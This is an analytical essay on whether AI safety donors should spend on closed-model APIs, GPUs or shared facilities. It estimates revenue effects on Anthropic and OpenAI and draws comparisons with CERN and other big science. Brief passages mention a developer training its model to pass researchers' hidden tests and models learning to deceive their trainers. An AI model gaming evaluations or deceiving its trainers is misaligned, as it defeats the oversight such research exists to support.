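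Less is known about OpenAI. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. About 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft. These figures do not show how much OpenAI keeps from an extra dollar of API sales, and they are already old for a company growing so fast.

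### What $100 million and $1 billion come to

The table compares the sum with four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. This assumes that the whole sum is spent on Claude in one year and that all of it is new revenue.

| | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's yearly revenue | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Time Anthropic takes to earn as much | 13 hours | 5.4 days |
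| Cost of serving the requests | $15 million | $150 million |
| Left after serving, bought directly | $85 million | $850 million |
| Left after serving, bought through a cloud reseller | $69 million | $690 million |
| Operating result at the average for January to September | −$4 million | −$38 million |

The last row uses the nine-month operating loss of $1.26 billion reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That row describes Anthropic's accounts as a whole, so the rows above it are a better guide to what a donor adds. For OpenAI, the same sums would have been 0.8% and 7.7% of revenue in 2025.

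Real programmes would send developers less than this, because they also pay for GPUs and people. In the estimate for one of Anthropic's August runs, $960 of the $1,560 went on inference. At that ratio, a $100 million pipeline would bring the developer $62 million in revenue, or about $52 million after serving costs. Spending all of the 2028 money in Chuzeville's model would take about 63 of Hobbhahn's largest grants, which would bring in about $3.9 billion, nearly 6% of Anthropic's current yearly revenue. That share would shrink if Anthropic kept growing or if grantees also used other developers.

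### The circle of donated shares

Much of this money would come from shares in the developers. For example, an employee gives Anthropic stock to a charity, the charity sells it and funds a safety group, and the group pays for work by Claude. Anthropic records that payment as revenue, which supports the price of the shares that employees have not yet given away.

The cash in this circle comes from the investors who buy the charity's Anthropic shares, and part of it ends up as Anthropic's revenue. At the IPO price, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its yearly revenue. If they valued a charity's purchases the same way, an extra $100 million a year would add about $2.2 billion to Anthropic's value. The founders' pledged shares, about 7.5% of the company, would gain about $165 million, more than the $100 million spent in the first year.

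That is an upper limit, and probably far too high. Investors are paying for expected growth across the economy, and would have little reason to expect a charity's purchases to grow as quickly or last as long. The gain would also happen only once, while the spending would recur every year.

Other shareholders bear some of the cost of the gifts through Anthropic's matching scheme, as Weinberg describes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. CNN Chile reports that the scheme cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If safety groups spent $1 billion a year on Claude, Anthropic would recover part of that from the $850 million left after serving costs.

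Amazon and Google have similarly circular ties to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A safety group that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon as a reseller and, indirectly, as Anthropic's supplier, and slightly raises the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation has the simplest conflict of interest, because on paper it owns part of any profit OpenAI makes from the foundation's grantees.

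### Does the revenue matter?

People who worry about these payments can point to their effect on revenue growth, which investors watch closely. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A new $1 billion a year would add $250 million a quarter, about 5% of that rise, and $100 million a year would add about 0.5%. A fund spending $100 million a year would also add one to the roughly 250 customers who spend more than $10 million a year, a count that Anthropic reports to investors.

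The other concerns do not depend much on the amount. A developer could tell regulators that its critics rely on its products. It could also learn from researchers' requests which tests they were building, and train its model to pass them. Business contracts usually stop companies from training on customers' data, but companies may still keep records to detect misuse. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing discusses data retention problems with its Fable model. Before sending any prompts, researchers working on hidden tests should probably find out how long the company keeps them.

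Dependence on one developer could be more serious. A team that builds its pipeline around one company's model has to adapt when the company retires the model, raises the price or suspends the account. It may also hesitate to publish something that would annoy the company. But customers who pay as they go can leave, and Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract. Leaving would be easier for a team that regularly tests its pipeline on a second model.

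The main argument that the money is too small to matter is that the developers already have so much. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has since raised $81.3 billion in the IPO. Its compute bill was about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, so the $85 million left from a $100 million purchase would cover about 19 hours of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth at the leading companies. If so, a little extra income would not let Anthropic train its next model any sooner.

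However, the research that donors buy is small as well. A fairer comparison is between the good done by a dollar of research and the harm done by the money that reaches the developer:

net benefit per dollar = b − 0.85 × a × h

Here b is the good done by a dollar of safety research, h is the harm done by an extra dollar going to the developer, and a is the share of the purchase that is new revenue. The total spent does not appear in the formula. If all the revenue is new, the purchase does more harm than good when h is more than about 1.2 times b. If half of the purchase only displaces sales to other customers, h must be more than about 2.4 times b.

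The scale of spending affects the answer through b and h. A sum of $100 million is nearly half of all strict AI safety funding in 2025, by Chuzeville's count, and about 0.15% of one developer's yearly revenue. An extra dollar usually achieves more where money is scarce, so b is probably much larger than h if the research is good. If agents produce work that nobody can use, as in the two trials by Kirgis and colleagues, b is close to zero and the donor has only given money to a developer. The risk of unusable work is a better reason for caution than the size of the payment.

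### Can buying chips slow developers?

Tyler John's *Just Compute* claims almost the opposite, that a charity can slow the leading companies by taking some of the world's limited supply of chips. This would be true if the number of chips were fixed and the charity took them from those companies.

Economists can estimate how much an extra buyer takes from others with the formula:

share taken from other buyers = D ÷ (D + S)

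D is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and S is the percentage by which suppliers increase production. If S is zero, every chip the charity buys is one fewer for somebody else. If D is 1, other buyers lose half a chip for each one the charity buys when S is 1, and a quarter of a chip when S is 3.

Supply has been tight in 2026, and over a few months S is probably close to zero, which supports John. But suppliers have time to respond to longer contracts. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. By November it had signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, with some deliveries due as late as 2031. Contracts like these give chip makers and cloud companies a strong reason to build more, and a charity's order would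 add slightly to it.

If a charity rents GPUs, the buyers who lose out may not be the leading AI developers. Anthropic's long contracts guarantee it a large supply whatever a charity does, and John accepts that renting would mostly push out other cloud customers. But Anthropic also rents at short notice, so it would still be affected somewhat. A charity renting $1 billion of GPUs a year would spend $250 million a quarter, equal to 5% of what Anthropic spent on short-term compute from July to September.

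Even on assumptions that strongly favour John, the delay is short. Suppose $1 billion of rentals took $1 billion of compute from Anthropic alone. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would lose about 2.5% of its compute for a year. Its compute spending was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, and at that growth rate it would make up 2.5% in about six days. A six-day delay for $1 billion would be hard to justify even to someone who very much wanted to slow AI down. The charity would also have to rent the same amount again the next year to maintain the shortfall, and Anthropic's rivals would lose nothing.

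Buying API access affects the supply of compute less than renting chips does. A $100 million purchase of Claude's output uses about $15 million of Anthropic's compute and leaves it $85 million to buy more compute. Spending $100 million on rented GPUs takes up to $100 million of compute off the market and pays the developer nothing. John's argument therefore gives a little support to buying GPUs over API credits.

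### What a formal model predicts

Slowing developers or helping one of them might also change how carefully they work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that race to develop a dangerous technology. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster:

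p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_s and X_p are the compute a company spends on safety and performance, and s and p are the resulting levels of each. A and B measure how productive the company is at safety and performance, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each improves with compute. The exponent θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The company avoids causing a disaster with probability s ÷ (1 + s).

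If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the company starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both kinds of spending lowers that chance to about 88% if θ is 1.5 and raises it to about 91% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when the companies are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β.

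John's charity would make compute slightly more expensive for everyone. Even if this slowed developers, it would be an improvement in the model only if θ were high enough. Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that more capable systems are much harder to make safe, so they would expect θ to be high. But there is little evidence on the value of θ, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

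Subsidising one company can make the outcome arbitrarily safe if the subsidy is large enough to put its rivals out of contention, because the winner no longer has to hurry. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, and often does when the company is only somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. If the company is much more careful, meaning it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, subsidising it is better than subsidising them. This result does not hold if any company in the race, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

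This weakens a common reason for being comfortable buying from one developer, that it seems more responsible than the others. But API spending differs somewhat from the subsidy in the model, which lowers the price of compute. The companies in the model can already spend as much as they find worthwhile, so a lump sum would not change their choices, but a larger prize would. If donors were expected to buy billions of dollars of AI labour from whoever had the best model, winning would be worth more, which in the model has the same effect as cheaper compute combined with a less harmful disaster.

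Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically over a range of values but did not prove them. Their model assumes that compute is the only input, that companies cannot enter or leave the race, and that all of them value safety only because a disaster would cost them the prize or harm them. The model is a useful warning against assuming that helping a careful company must increase safety, but a donor can't use it to estimate the size of a particular purchase's effect.

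### Free credits

Developers also give researchers free API credits, which cost donors nothing and bring developers no revenue. At a serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of credit, a $1,000 award costs Anthropic about $150, or up to $1,000 if it has to turn away a paying customer to honour it.

Credits could still make researchers less independent. A company can stop providing them after an unwelcome result, and a group that has planned its year around them would struggle to replace them quickly. That risk could affect what the group studies or how it words a finding, even without a threat from the company.

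Evaluators differ in what they accept from AI companies. METR says it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and credits they provided. Transluce has a similar policy in its pilot at OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's other testers turn down both cash and credits. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute can rely on public budgets.

It is reasonable to treat credits differently from cash. Credits can't pay salaries, so no evaluator's personal income depends on them, and evaluators can't test a closed model without access to it. The distinction is weaker for work that relies on agents, where inference may be the largest cost in the budget. A group that refuses $50,000 in fees but accepts $5 million of credits has avoided only the smaller source of financial dependence on the developer.

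Donors could reduce the risk cheaply by promising to replace any credits that a company withdraws after a critical report. If 20 groups each used $500,000 of credits a year, or $10 million in all, and companies withdrew a tenth of them, donors would pay $1 million. They would probably pay less, since a company gains little by withdrawing credits that a donor will replace. Groups could also publish how much they receive, at almost no cost.

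### Ways to send developers less

A donor can limit payments to the developers of closed models in several ways. The table shows how much of a $100 million budget a developer with Anthropic's costs would keep after serving costs.

| How the $100 million is spent | Left for the developer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model at full price | $85 million | Largest payment to the developer |
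| Closed model at half price, with twice the use | About $70 million | The group owes its discount to the company it studies |
| Closed-model agents plus GPU time, in the August proportions | About $52 million | Suits only work that needs many GPU experiments |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | Nothing directly | Weaker agents, and staff to run them |
| Open-weight model on owned GPUs | Nothing directly | The same, plus the risk of idle hardware |

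A discount reduces the payment much more if the donor uses it to save money. Work that costs $100 million at full price would cost $50 million at half price and leave the developer about $35 million. A shared fund that bought for many safety groups would be one of Anthropic's larger customers, so it could ask for a discount like this. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so lower prices for large buyers are normal.

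Renting GPUs can also send money to an AI developer, depending on who owns the GPUs. Google and Microsoft build their own AI models, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Smaller clouds are more independent, but several depend on AI developers as customers. Tom's Hardware lists contracts under which Anthropic will pay Lambda about $41.3 billion and Nscale up to $44.6 billion. A cloud like Voltage Park, which has links to a charity, is probably a better fit for a donor who wants to avoid funding AI developers, though its other customers may include AI companies.

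Using open-weight models lowers quality more for some tasks than for others. Researchers already use them as the models under study, which sends no money to the developers of closed models. Using them as the research agents is harder, because a weaker agent may need more attempts and more human checking, and reviewers' time is already scarce. If an open-weight agent cost $4 an hour to run and needed one extra hour of checking, at $150 an hour, for every 20 hours of work, its total cost would be $11.50 an hour. A closed model that cost $4 an hour and didn't need the extra checking would be much cheaper, even though its developer could keep up to $3.40 of that.

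A team can test whether closed models save reviewers' time by running the same scored task on closed and open models and counting the hours people spend on the results. It could then use closed models where they clearly save time and open models for the rest. It could also keep hidden tests of a developer's models off that developer's servers until the day the team runs them.

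## What big science shows about buying equipment

Other sciences have bought expensive equipment for decades, and their accounts show whether a field can spend more without adding people. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, popularised the term "big science" for such research. In 1961 he warned that it tempts people to spend money instead of thinking. In AI safety, that could mean rerunning an experiment with ambiguous results on a model ten times larger when a better-designed small experiment would settle the question.

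Weinberg also had great faith in engineering. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining "technological fix" in 1965 for engineering that gets around problems usually seen as social or political. Buying compute because trained researchers are scarce is a fix of this sort.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century, which is growth of about 5% to 7% a year (Pendlebury, *Science's Go-Go Growth*). Price argued that this growth had to slow down, because another hundredfold increase would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" and twice as much money as people had (reproduced in Today in Science History).

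AI safety is small enough to grow much faster than that for a while. If it grows 25% a year, as the MATS figures suggest, it will double in about three years. But Price assumed that scientists and spending would grow together, and the case for compute depends on spending growing much faster than the number of researchers.

### What a collider costs

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European particle physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. CERN spent 6.51 billion Swiss francs (CHF) on building the machine and on its share of the detectors and computing. A third of that went on staff. From 2009 to 2012 the LHC cost about CHF 1.1 billion a year to run. At that rate, six years of running costs about as much as construction.

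The table shows how CERN spent its money in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

| What the money paid for | CHF million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Site, administration, safety, energy and other central costs | 593 | 42% |
| Running the accelerators | 305 | 22% |
| Experiments, scientific computing and support for scientists | 174 | 12% |
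| Upgrades, new technology and studies of future machines | 327 | 23% |
| Total | 1,398 | |

People were CERN's largest expense. Staff, fellows, graduates and visiting associates cost about CHF 804 million, or 57% of the total. Running the LHC machine cost CHF 125 million and took 294 of CERN's 2,681 full-time-equivalent staff. Upgrading the LHC and its detectors cost another CHF 171 million.

A GPU cluster would avoid some of CERN's overheads. CERN has to run a large site, handle radioactive waste and look after thousands of visitors, whereas researchers can use GPUs from anywhere. But computing at CERN also needs many people. Staff accounted for about 60% of the CHF 70 million it spent on scientific computing and general computing services in 2025. That total includes services such as office systems, so a research cluster would need fewer people for its size.

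### Equipment that draws people in

At the end of 2025, CERN had 12,639 registered users, nearly five for each staff member on its own budget. Most of these users work for universities and institutes elsewhere, so their salaries do not appear in CERN's accounts. The four main LHC experiments alone had 3,283 doctoral students. If each cost CHF 50,000 a year, they would add CHF 164 million a year to the cost of the science, more than it costs to run the LHC machine.

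Papers based on large instruments also have very long author lists. The joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass published in 2015 by ATLAS and CMS, the two biggest LHC experiments, has more than 5,000 authors. These lists include people who built and operate the detectors as well as those who analysed the data, so they are a rough guide to how many people the equipment needs.

The LHC did raise spending per scientist. CERN spent about CHF 110,000 per user in 2025. A franc has recently been worth somewhat more than a dollar, so this is not far below the $192,000 of compute a year that MATS offers at its highest rate. But building a collider also creates thousands of jobs for physicists, so it would not have helped a donor get around a shortage of them.

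After the machine was built, it produced much more data with almost the same number of people. The figures below come from the appendices to CERN's report.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN staff (full-time equivalent, core budget) | 2,539 | 2,575 | +1% |
| Users | 11,860 | 12,639 | +7% |
| Collisions delivered to ATLAS (inverse femtobarns, a measure of their number) | 39 | 125 | 3.2 times |
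| Detector data recorded (petabytes) | 39 | 252 | 6.5 times |
| Papers from the four main LHC experiments | 277 | 253 | −9% |

The number of papers did not grow with the data. Papers take years to write, and the count varies a lot from year to year (it was 330 in 2024). The count also misses improvements in quality. For example, ATLAS used several years of data to find evidence that the Higgs boson sometimes decays into two muons, which happens too rarely to show up in a smaller data set. But the table suggests that the number of papers depends more on people than on data, and that extra data mostly makes each result more precise. A safety team with ten times the compute might write about as many papers as before, with smaller error bars.

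Physicists cope with so much data because software discards most of it. In 2025 ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion experiment, used automatic selection to cut the proton collision data it had to store long-term to 4.5% of the original volume. This works because physicists decide beforehand which collisions are worth keeping. People who direct AI research agents have to make a similar choice, but nobody yet knows how to write a rule for making it on open-ended safety questions.

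### Spending on equipment can be slow

A large equipment budget can be harder to spend than a hiring budget. According to its 2025 accounts, CERN spent 100% of its revised budget for personnel but only 89% of its budget for materials, and 77% of the part meant for goods, consumables and supplies. It moved about CHF 84 million of materials spending to later years because of delays to contracts, construction work and deliveries. Next-Generation Triggers, a computing project funded by donations, spent only 84% of its budget, mainly because it postponed some hardware purchases.

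CERN buys unusual equipment, and several suppliers may never have made anything like it. GPUs are standard products, so a donor can buy or rent them much faster. But a new cluster also needs a building, power and cooling, which can be late too. According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, scientists began thinking about the LHC in the early 1980s, but CERN's governing council did not approve it until December 1994. A donor who expects AI to change greatly within a few years can't wait that long.

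### Telescopes and gene sequencing

The Hubble Space Telescope cost $1.5 billion at launch and the LHC cost about $4 billion, according to CERN's *Cost comparisons*. Hubble has probably cost more to run since its launch in 1990 than it cost to build. NASA has recently spent somewhat less than $100 million a year to operate it, and astronauts repaired and upgraded it five times. Astronomers have used it for more than 20,000 papers.

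Many of those papers reuse old observations. The original team may have exclusive use of its data for a period, after which the observations go into a public archive and other astronomers use them to study different questions. This produces more research from the same telescope time, though astronomers still have to do the work. Compute can also produce reusable results, such as model checkpoints or records of agents' experiments. A donor could require grantees to publish these when safe, which would make each GPU-hour useful to more people.

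Gene sequencing is a clear example of equipment replacing labour. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost the United States about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. About 20 centres in six countries sequenced roughly 3 billion DNA letters. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by around 2020. Machines took over nearly all the steps technicians had done by hand, and a small laboratory can now order a genome sequence, which once took an international programme to produce.

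This made one part of biology far cheaper, but biologists still have to decide whose genomes to sequence, find out which differences between them matter, and test whether a suspected gene causes a disease. AI agents seem to be having a similar effect on safety research, making methods easy to test while people still design the measures.

The falling price also affects whether to spend now or wait. Most of the fall came after the project had finished, when new kinds of machine arrived, so a funder who had waited until 2020 could have sequenced more than 100,000 times as many genomes for the same money. But the early work was still useful, because the newer machines read DNA in short pieces, and laboratories usually order these pieces by comparing them with the project's reference sequence. For AI safety, this favours early spending on things that later work will need, such as good benchmarks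 and well-documented models, more than on large numbers of agent-hours.

In 1988 Frank Press, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, started a public argument over science funding priorities. The Scientist's *Little Science, Big Science* describes some scientists' worry that the country could not pay for a giant new collider, the genome project and a space station without cutting support for individual researchers.

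This worry applies less to AI safety if, as Chuzeville expects, donors have more money than the field can use. A large cluster would then not take grants from smaller groups, though it could still hire away their engineers.

### Who gets time on a shared instrument

Researchers who want to use a shared instrument usually apply for time on it. The Hubble telescope works this way, and so do X-ray light sources, which produce intense beams for studying things such as proteins and batteries. Applicants describe the experiment, explain why it needs this instrument and say how much time it will take. Staff check that the experiment is safe and feasible, and a panel of scientists ranks the proposals. The facility then grants time in order of rank until none is left. Academic users generally pay nothing if they publish their results.

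CERN runs some of its smaller facilities for many visiting groups in turn. In 2025 ISOLDE, which makes beams of radioactive atoms, served 50 experiments, and n_TOF, a neutron facility, hosted 30. The work ranged from studying exotic nuclei to testing battery materials and dating buried quartz. Each experiment needs technical help to set up, so how many a facility can serve depends partly on its staff.

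Popular instruments are oversubscribed. Astronomers, for example, usually request several times as much time on Hubble as is available. This shows that many astronomers want to use it, but not that several Hubbles would be worth building. The time is free, so applicants only have to decide whether it is worth the effort of writing a proposal, and they may ask for more than they need. Rejected applicants often apply again the next year, so the same idea can be counted more than once.

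A better guide is how good the rejected proposals are. A panel might have 1,000 hours to give out and get requests for 5,000. If the proposals just below the cut-off are nearly as good as those just above it, another 1,000 hours would be well used. If quality drops sharply there, the facility is about the right size, even though applicants requested five times the hours available. CAIS, which closed its cluster to most new outside applicants, could learn how much the unmet demand is worth by ranking a round of applications, admitting some projects from just below the cut-off, and later comparing their results with those of projects just above it.

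Peer review of this sort would cost little compared with a large cluster. If 500 groups applied each year and three people each spent two hours reading every application, the reviewing would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one expert's time. At $150 an hour that is $450,000, less than half a percent of a $100 million compute budget. Checking the output of agents would take far more expert time.

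### How far chips resemble colliders

Big science is a poor guide to how much money can be spent on compute per person, because GPU clusters need fewer staff for their cost than colliders do. The table compares the share of spending that goes to people.

| Project | Share spent on people |
|---|---|
| CERN, 2025 | 57% |
| Building the LHC | 33% |
| Proposed "CERN for AI" | 14% |
| The 256-GPU cluster costed earlier, without user support | 13% |
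| Hobbhahn's largest grant, including overhead | 7% |

Only the first two rows show actual spending. The rest are plans or estimates, and no row includes the salaries of outside users.

GPU clusters also need replacing sooner, and hardware makes up more of their yearly cost. If CERN's construction spending on the LHC is spread over 15 years of use, it comes to CHF 434 million a year, or about 28% of the yearly cost of building and running it. In the 256-GPU example, hardware that lasts four years accounts for 67% of the yearly cost. The LHC delivered slightly more collisions in 2025 than in the year before, and CERN expects its upgrade to keep it useful for many more years. A GPU cluster of the same age would be nearly worthless. Compute can therefore absorb large sums every year, but partly because owners have to keep replacing their hardware.

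Physicists had to pool their money to build the LHC because they couldn't rent a comparable collider. Researchers can rent GPUs from dozens of companies, which removes the main reason for a field to own a central facility, except for jobs too large for one group to pay for or run. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent is probably a controlled study that trains several large models, such as the one estimated earlier at $110 million. A central facility that ran a few of these studies and shared the models would be more like CERN than one that handed out small amounts of GPU time.

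Unique equipment is also risky. In 2025 a faulty part in a vacuum module forced CERN to limit the intensity of one of the LHC's two beams for the second half of the year. Losing one GPU in a cluster of thousands hardly matters to researchers who run small jobs, although it can interrupt a large training run. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the giant collider that had worried Press's colleagues, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it, and the partly dug tunnel was of little use to anyone. The owner of an unwanted GPU cluster can sell the chips or rent them out.

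### A "CERN for AI"

Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but few have said what it would cost or how many people it would employ. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, did so in 2024. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed that the European Union and its partners build an institution to develop AI that people can trust. They put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years:

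| Item | Cost over three years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion | 41% |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 21% |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion | 16% |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion | 14% |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | 5% |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion | 3% |

The institution would cost €10.5 billion a year, more than the $6.84 billion that Chuzeville expects donors to supply in 2028. Each superchip contains two GPUs, so the institution would have about 133 GPUs for each member of staff, compared with the 11 or so that the highest MATS budget would rent. But this plan, the most detailed one for spending billions on compute, also calls for 3,000 staff, nearly three times the estimated number of AI safety researchers in the world. Most of the staff would not need to be safety specialists,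 because the institution would also build commercial models and applications.

Juijn and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that compute attracts talent, since many academics moved to companies to test their ideas at a larger scale. CSET's survey offers little support for this, except among heavy users of compute. Juijn and colleagues also say that the project will fail if it can't recruit the people it needs.

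They accept that the institution could rent its chips, but prefer to own them because renting would leave Europe dependent on foreign cloud companies. A safety donor has less reason to care about that dependence. They also suggest that if the project failed, Europe could recover most of the infrastructure investment by renting the clusters to companies and academics. The amount recovered would depend on rental prices at the time, and the chips would lose value before it was clear that the project had failed.

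The follow-up by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), *Building CERN for AI*, keeps the estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion and says more about who would choose the research. As at DARPA, the US defence research agency, programme directors would spend three months defending a plan to leaders and outside experts, then get wide freedom over spending for five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues also want "systems engineers" to connect the programmes with each other and with people who could use the results, and note that DARPA spent 7% to 9% of its research budget on such staff in 2017.

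At DARPA's rate, coordinating a $100 million pipeline would cost $7 million to $9 million. Hobbhahn allows $8 million for all the staff and overhead on his largest grant, so coordination alone would use up about the whole amount and leave little or nothing for the people who run the pipeline or check its results. A single pipeline needs less coordination than DARPA's hundreds of varied projects, but the comparison suggests that Hobbhahn's figure is low.

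### Agreed targets

Physicists knew what they wanted from the LHC. Theorists had predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and calculations implied that a collider this powerful would either find it or show that something else played its role. The LHC's ATLAS and CMS experiments found the Higgs in 2012. The genome project had an even simpler target, to sequence a known number of DNA letters within a maximum error rate, so its funders could measure progress in letters per dollar.

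Much of safety research has no such target. Nobody can calculate how large a model must be before it learns to deceive its trainers, so an experiment may find no deception only because the model was too small. Some parts of the field do have targets, such as reducing the ten failures measured in Anthropic's August experiment. Spending on those could work more like sequencing, with costs that fall as agents improve, but a model that passes all ten tests may still be unsafe in other ways.

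Petropoulos and colleagues argue that big institutions do not need a definite goal at the start. They say CERN began as an aspiration to stop scientists leaving for America and help unite Europe after the war. This is a fair point about founding an institution, and it supports paying for a group of good researchers before anyone knows what they will find. It is weaker support for buying equipment, because CERN's members approved the LHC only after more than a decade of work on what it should do. A safety funder could likewise pay a team to design a large experiment, and to say what each possible result would mean, before buying the compute for it.

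CERN also checks results by having two teams study the same kind of collisions with separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which different teams built and run. In 2025 the detectors received almost identical amounts of data, and CERN spent about CHF 18 million on one and CHF 17 million on the other. Physicists trusted the discovery of the Higgs boson partly because both teams found it. AI safety donors could similarly pay two teams to run the same important experiment independently. For the study of how stories about AI affect larger models, a second set of four training runs would cost about $22 million. That would be a good use of money donors can't otherwise spend, provided they can find a second team.
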